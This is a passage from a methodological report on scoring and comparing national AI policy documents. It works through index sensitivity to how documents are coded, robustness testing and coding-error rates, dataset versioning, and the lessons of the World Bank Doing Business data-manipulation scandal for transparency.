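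As an invented example, a ministry's "AI Safety Framework" applies to all sectors and to both government and companies. The ministry consulted the public, named a body to carry it out and wrote a plan, but set no budget and no monitoring. The framework covers half of the themes, and the country has one related programme. It is unclear from the title whether the document is a policy or a guideline. The table shows its score as each, along with the scores that a binding law or a draft with the same features would get.

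| | Binding law | Non-binding policy | Guideline | Draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document type | 12 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Applies across sectors | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Consultation | 1 | 1 | Not collected | Not collected |
| Implementation | 0.5 | 0.5 | Not collected | Not collected |
| Themes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One programme | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total out of 22 | 17 | 15 | 10.5 | 4.5 |
| Score out of 100 | 77 | 68 | 48 | 20 |

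Choosing "guideline" instead of "policy" lowers the country's score by 4.5 points. That is more than the four points available for everything else that coders record about the document's content and preparation, and more than twice the gap between the non-binding policy and the binding law. The index is therefore much more sensitive to what a ministry calls its document than to whether the document is binding.

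This one subject has a weight of 3 percent in the final score, so the choice moves the country's score by only 0.6 points. But a national AI policy usually covers several subjects. If this document is the country's only one on five subjects, one in each dimension, and coders make the same choice for all five, the final score moves by 3.7 points.

Where a country has two documents on a subject, Adeleke and colleagues average their points, because they assume that the two complement each other. Suppose a country has the binding law in the table, worth 15 points without the programme, and then adds the guideline, worth 8.5. Its average falls to 11.75, and its score on the subject drops from 77 to 62.5, although it has only added guidance to a law. But if the law applies only to public bodies, adding the guideline raises the country's points. Alone, the law gets half its points, or 7.5. With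 the guideline, the halving no longer applies, and the average is again 11.75. Using only the higher-scoring document would avoid the drop, and the index already does something similar for programmes, counting only the document with more of them.

### What the robustness test covers

Adeleke and colleagues report a test that many index makers skip, recalculating the ranking in 47 ways with different weights, scales and kinds of average. Under the linear methods, which are closest to the index's own, about a third of countries move by five places or fewer and about two thirds by ten or fewer, while the rest, some 47 countries, move by more than ten. The ranking is quite sensitive to the weights and much less sensitive to leaving out any single indicator. The biggest changes come from geometric averages, which lower the score of a country that does well in one area and badly in another.

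The published ranges are narrower than the full results, because they use only 15 linear models and drop each country's highest and lowest rank. Norway is first throughout. China is 42nd, with a range of 40 to 72, and South Africa is 77th, with a range of 48 to 79. These two ranges overlap between 48th and 72nd place, so the ranks alone make China's lead look more certain than it is.

All 47 rankings use the same codes, so if a coder mistook a guideline for a policy and the index's reviewers missed it, the mistake is in every ranking. The ranges therefore show how much the ranking depends on the formula, but not how much it depends on how coders read the documents. An outside team could estimate the uncertainty from coding because the index publishes its survey data and scoring script. The team could recode a sample of documents, measure how often the type changes, then change types at random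 at that rate and recalculate the ranks a thousand times.

### How coding errors change a ranking

Suppose two countries' scores on five criteria would total 10 and 9 if coded correctly. Suppose also that each code has a 15 percent chance of being one point off, and that errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low. Most teams would be pleased with this accuracy.

The comparison uses ten codes, and the chance that all ten are right is 20 percent. Because errors can cancel out, the chance that the lead stays at exactly one point is higher, at 35 percent. Errors widen the lead in half of the remaining cases and shrink it in the other half. A one-point lead that shrinks becomes a tie or a reversal, which happens about 32 percent of the time. In roughly two thirds of those cases the countries tie, and in the rest the wrong one comes first.

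A two-point lead disappears or reverses about 10 percent of the time, and a three-point lead does so about 2 percent of the time. With this error rate, a project could reasonably say that a country three points ahead scores higher, but it shouldn't say so about a country one point ahead.

A coder effect makes this worse because its errors don't cancel. If a strict coder makes errors at the same 15 percent rate but always scores the leading country too low, and the other country's codes are all correct, the lead disappears or reverses 56 percent of the time.

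The simplest remedy is to publish a range. In this example, a country's measured score is within one point of the correct score about 92 percent of the time, so the two countries would appear as "9 to 11" and "8 to 10". The error rate should come from comparing ordinary codes with settled ones in a blind recoding. The rate at which two coders disagree can be nearly twice as high as the error rate if they make mistakes independently.

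Bands such as "high", "medium" and "low" are easier to read than scores, but countries near a border can land in the wrong band. If "high" starts at 10, a country whose correct score is exactly 10 will fall into "medium" 24 percent of the time. Countries within a point of a border should be marked. Bands work better when they describe the law instead of dividing up a total score. Labels such as "binding duty with a penalty", "binding duty without a penalty" and "recommendation only" can also be wrong, but a reader can check them against a passage in the law.

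### Keeping the comparison current

A comparison starts to go out of date the day its search closes. The team can keep updating a working copy and publish numbered snapshots that never change. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA Dataset* (2026) does this. Version 1.30.0, of 16 June 2026, is a single file with a checksum, a short string calculated from the file's contents. A researcher who downloads the file later can recalculate the string to check whether the file has changed. A study that cites the version number lets others work from the same records.

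The dataset needs separate date fields for adoption, entry into force and repeal. When a law changes, the coder adds an end date to the old record and opens a new one, so that the team can reconstruct the law on any day. For example, none of the three scope thresholds from California, South Korea and New York was in force on 1 January 2025, two were in force on 1 February 2026, and on current plans all three will be in force on 1 February 2027. If the dataset had only a "current status" field, the next update would erase the first two counts. Executive Order 14110 should also stay in the dataset, with its repeal date, because a study of 2024 needs it.

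The log should give the reason for each change, because the reason decides what happens to earlier editions:

| Reason for the change | What happens to earlier editions |
|---|---|
| The law changed | Their figures stay as they were |
| The team found an older text it had missed | Correct them from the date the text took effect |
| A coder made a mistake or reconsidered | Correct them wherever the same text was in force |
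| The coding guide changed | Recode them under the new rule, or mark a break in the series |

Suppose a project reports that 12 countries had a duty to report AI incidents in 2026 and 17 had one in 2027. Between the two counts, the team logged two countries that passed new laws and one that repealed its law. It also found older laws it had missed in three countries, and a broader definition added one more. With the missed laws included and the 2027 definition applied, the 2026 figure would have been 16. The published figures therefore rose by five, although the number of countries with a duty rose by only one.

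The Global Index had this problem between its 2024 and 2026 editions. The second edition merged two parts of the score, dropped the work of universities and companies, and made background conditions 30 percent of the total instead of an adjustment to it. Draft policies, which used to count as government actions, can now count as policy documents. Adeleke and colleagues therefore advise against comparing overall scores across editions. They compare only facts recorded in both, such as whether a document exists, its type, and whether it is binding. Where the subject headings had changed, they re-sorted the old evidence. For instance, the second edition split the labour protection heading in two, so they assigned the old evidence to one or both of the new headings.

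The index's press release, which appears in the EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, follows that advice by reporting that the average country in the Global North had policy documents on 8.2 of the index's subjects in the first edition and 11.1 in the second. These counts measure change better than a score does, but part of the rise may be one law counted in many countries, because the index can accept EU laws as equivalent to national ones and the AI Act entered into force between the two editions.

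According to the World Bank's *Report on the Integrity of the “Ease of Doing Business” Indicators*, external auditors found in 2018 that well-meant changes of method had made the Bank's business rankings hard to compare over time. A team that changes its method should code at least one year under both the old and the new rules, so that readers can see how much of a jump in the results comes from the new method.

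### Pressure on the Doing Business scores

Those business rankings ended because of a different problem. Each year the Bank's Doing Business report ranked about 190 countries on how easy their rules made it to run a company. Governments cared a great deal about their rank. *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, by the Bank's own Independent Evaluation Group, reports that Indonesia's president told ministries to draft plans for reaching 40th place, and that India and Morocco aimed for the top 50.

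The Doing Business report had a published method, about 490,000 data points a year and three layers of review. The World Bank's internal audit, *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020), shows that these did little to prevent manipulation. Of 15 team members the auditors interviewed, nine reported pressure to manipulate data, and eight said they had done it. Staff identified nine irregular changes in the 2018 and 2020 editions, and five had passed all three layers of review. The reviewers belonged to the same team and answered to the same managers.

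In October 2017, the finished 2018 edition of the World Bank's *Doing Business* showed China falling from 78th place to 85th. The Bank was then asking its member countries, including China, for more capital. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), a later report for the Bank by the law firm WilmerHale, found that senior officials pressed for a better rank and that a few team leaders then looked for data points open to a "reasonable question". One was a judgement about a Chinese law on secured lending. The team had at first refused to give China full credit for the law, but now gave it more. A team leader told the investigators that this code was ideal to change because experts disagreed about the law's effect and no other country had a similar law whose score would also have to change.

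With two other changes, that was enough to put China back in 78th place. Scroll.in's *Ease of doing business* quotes the Bank's correction, which lowered China's score from 65.3 to 64.5. That difference of 0.8 points had raised China's rank by seven places. The investigators attributed part of the pressure to the Bank's chief executive at the time, Kristalina Georgieva, who told Devex that she disagreed fundamentally with the findings about her role.

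The Bank had written down how to score a law but had written much less about who could change a score and when. In 2019 Simeon Djankov, a director at the Bank and co-author of the revised shareholder index, brought forward a new method for scoring the protection of minority investors. Machen and colleagues found that he did so weeks before publication, after learning that the method would lower Azerbaijan's score. Staff said this broke a rule against announcing and applying a new method in the same year, but nobody could produce the rule in writing. Djankov maintained that the change made the report more accurate, and the Bank's managers later called it technically sound. Even if they are right, a team should decide on a new method before anyone knows which countries' scores it will lower.

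The World Bank published corrections for four countries in December 2020 (World Bank, 2020) and discontinued the report nine months later (World Bank, 2021).

An AI policy index could face similar pressure, above all if a government funds it or buys advice from the organisation behind it. The Bank sold countries advice on the very rules it ranked, which many of its staff described to the investigators as a conflict of interest. Some protection is cheap:

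- The team freezes the codes before anyone calculates a rank, and keeps the ranks to itself until publication.
- After the freeze, every change needs a quoted passage, the name of whoever asked for it and written approval from two people.
- Governments can point out missing laws, but all of them get the same deadline and the same form.
- Someone outside the team compares the frozen codes with the published ones and reports the differences.

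Where experts disagree about a judgement code, calculating the score under each reading shows in advance how much room there is for manipulation.

### What to publish

Readers can't see whether a team followed its own rules unless it publishes more than the results. Machen and colleagues recommended that the Bank consider opening its underlying data to outside researchers each year as an independent check. For a comparison of AI laws, the release should contain:

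1. Every version of the coding guide, with the change log.
2. The quotation and article number behind each code, with a saved copy of the text where copyright allows. For a confirmed absence, the sources and search terms.
3. Each coder's original code, the adjudicated code and the reason for any difference.
4. Agreement figures for each field and language, with the number of records and the margin of error.
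5. The script or formula that turns codes into categories, counts or scores.

Teams most often leave out the original codes, perhaps because they show how much the coders disagreed. They are also what an outsider needs most. If adjudicators changed 30 codes and 27 of the changes raised the same country's score, the final table would look normal, but anyone with the original codes could quickly spot the pattern. The coders can appear as A, B and C, so that nobody has to defend an early mistake under their own name. Experts who spoke in confidence can also stay anonymous, provided no code depends only on what they said.

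The Global Index publishes more than most projects. Its repository holds the researchers' handbook, the survey data, a document on how it applies EU law, and the scoring script, so anyone can recalculate a country's score or try other weights. The list of files doesn't include the audit trail of reviewers' corrections or any figures on how often two people coding the same country agreed. Publishing the researchers' original codes would let outsiders measure how much the review changed them.

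A small team can do all this with a spreadsheet and a few text files in a public archive. To test the release, the team can give the files to someone who has never worked on the project and ask why the EU's entry is "threshold notice". That person should be able to trace the entry from the summary table to the sentence in Article 52 without asking anyone for help.
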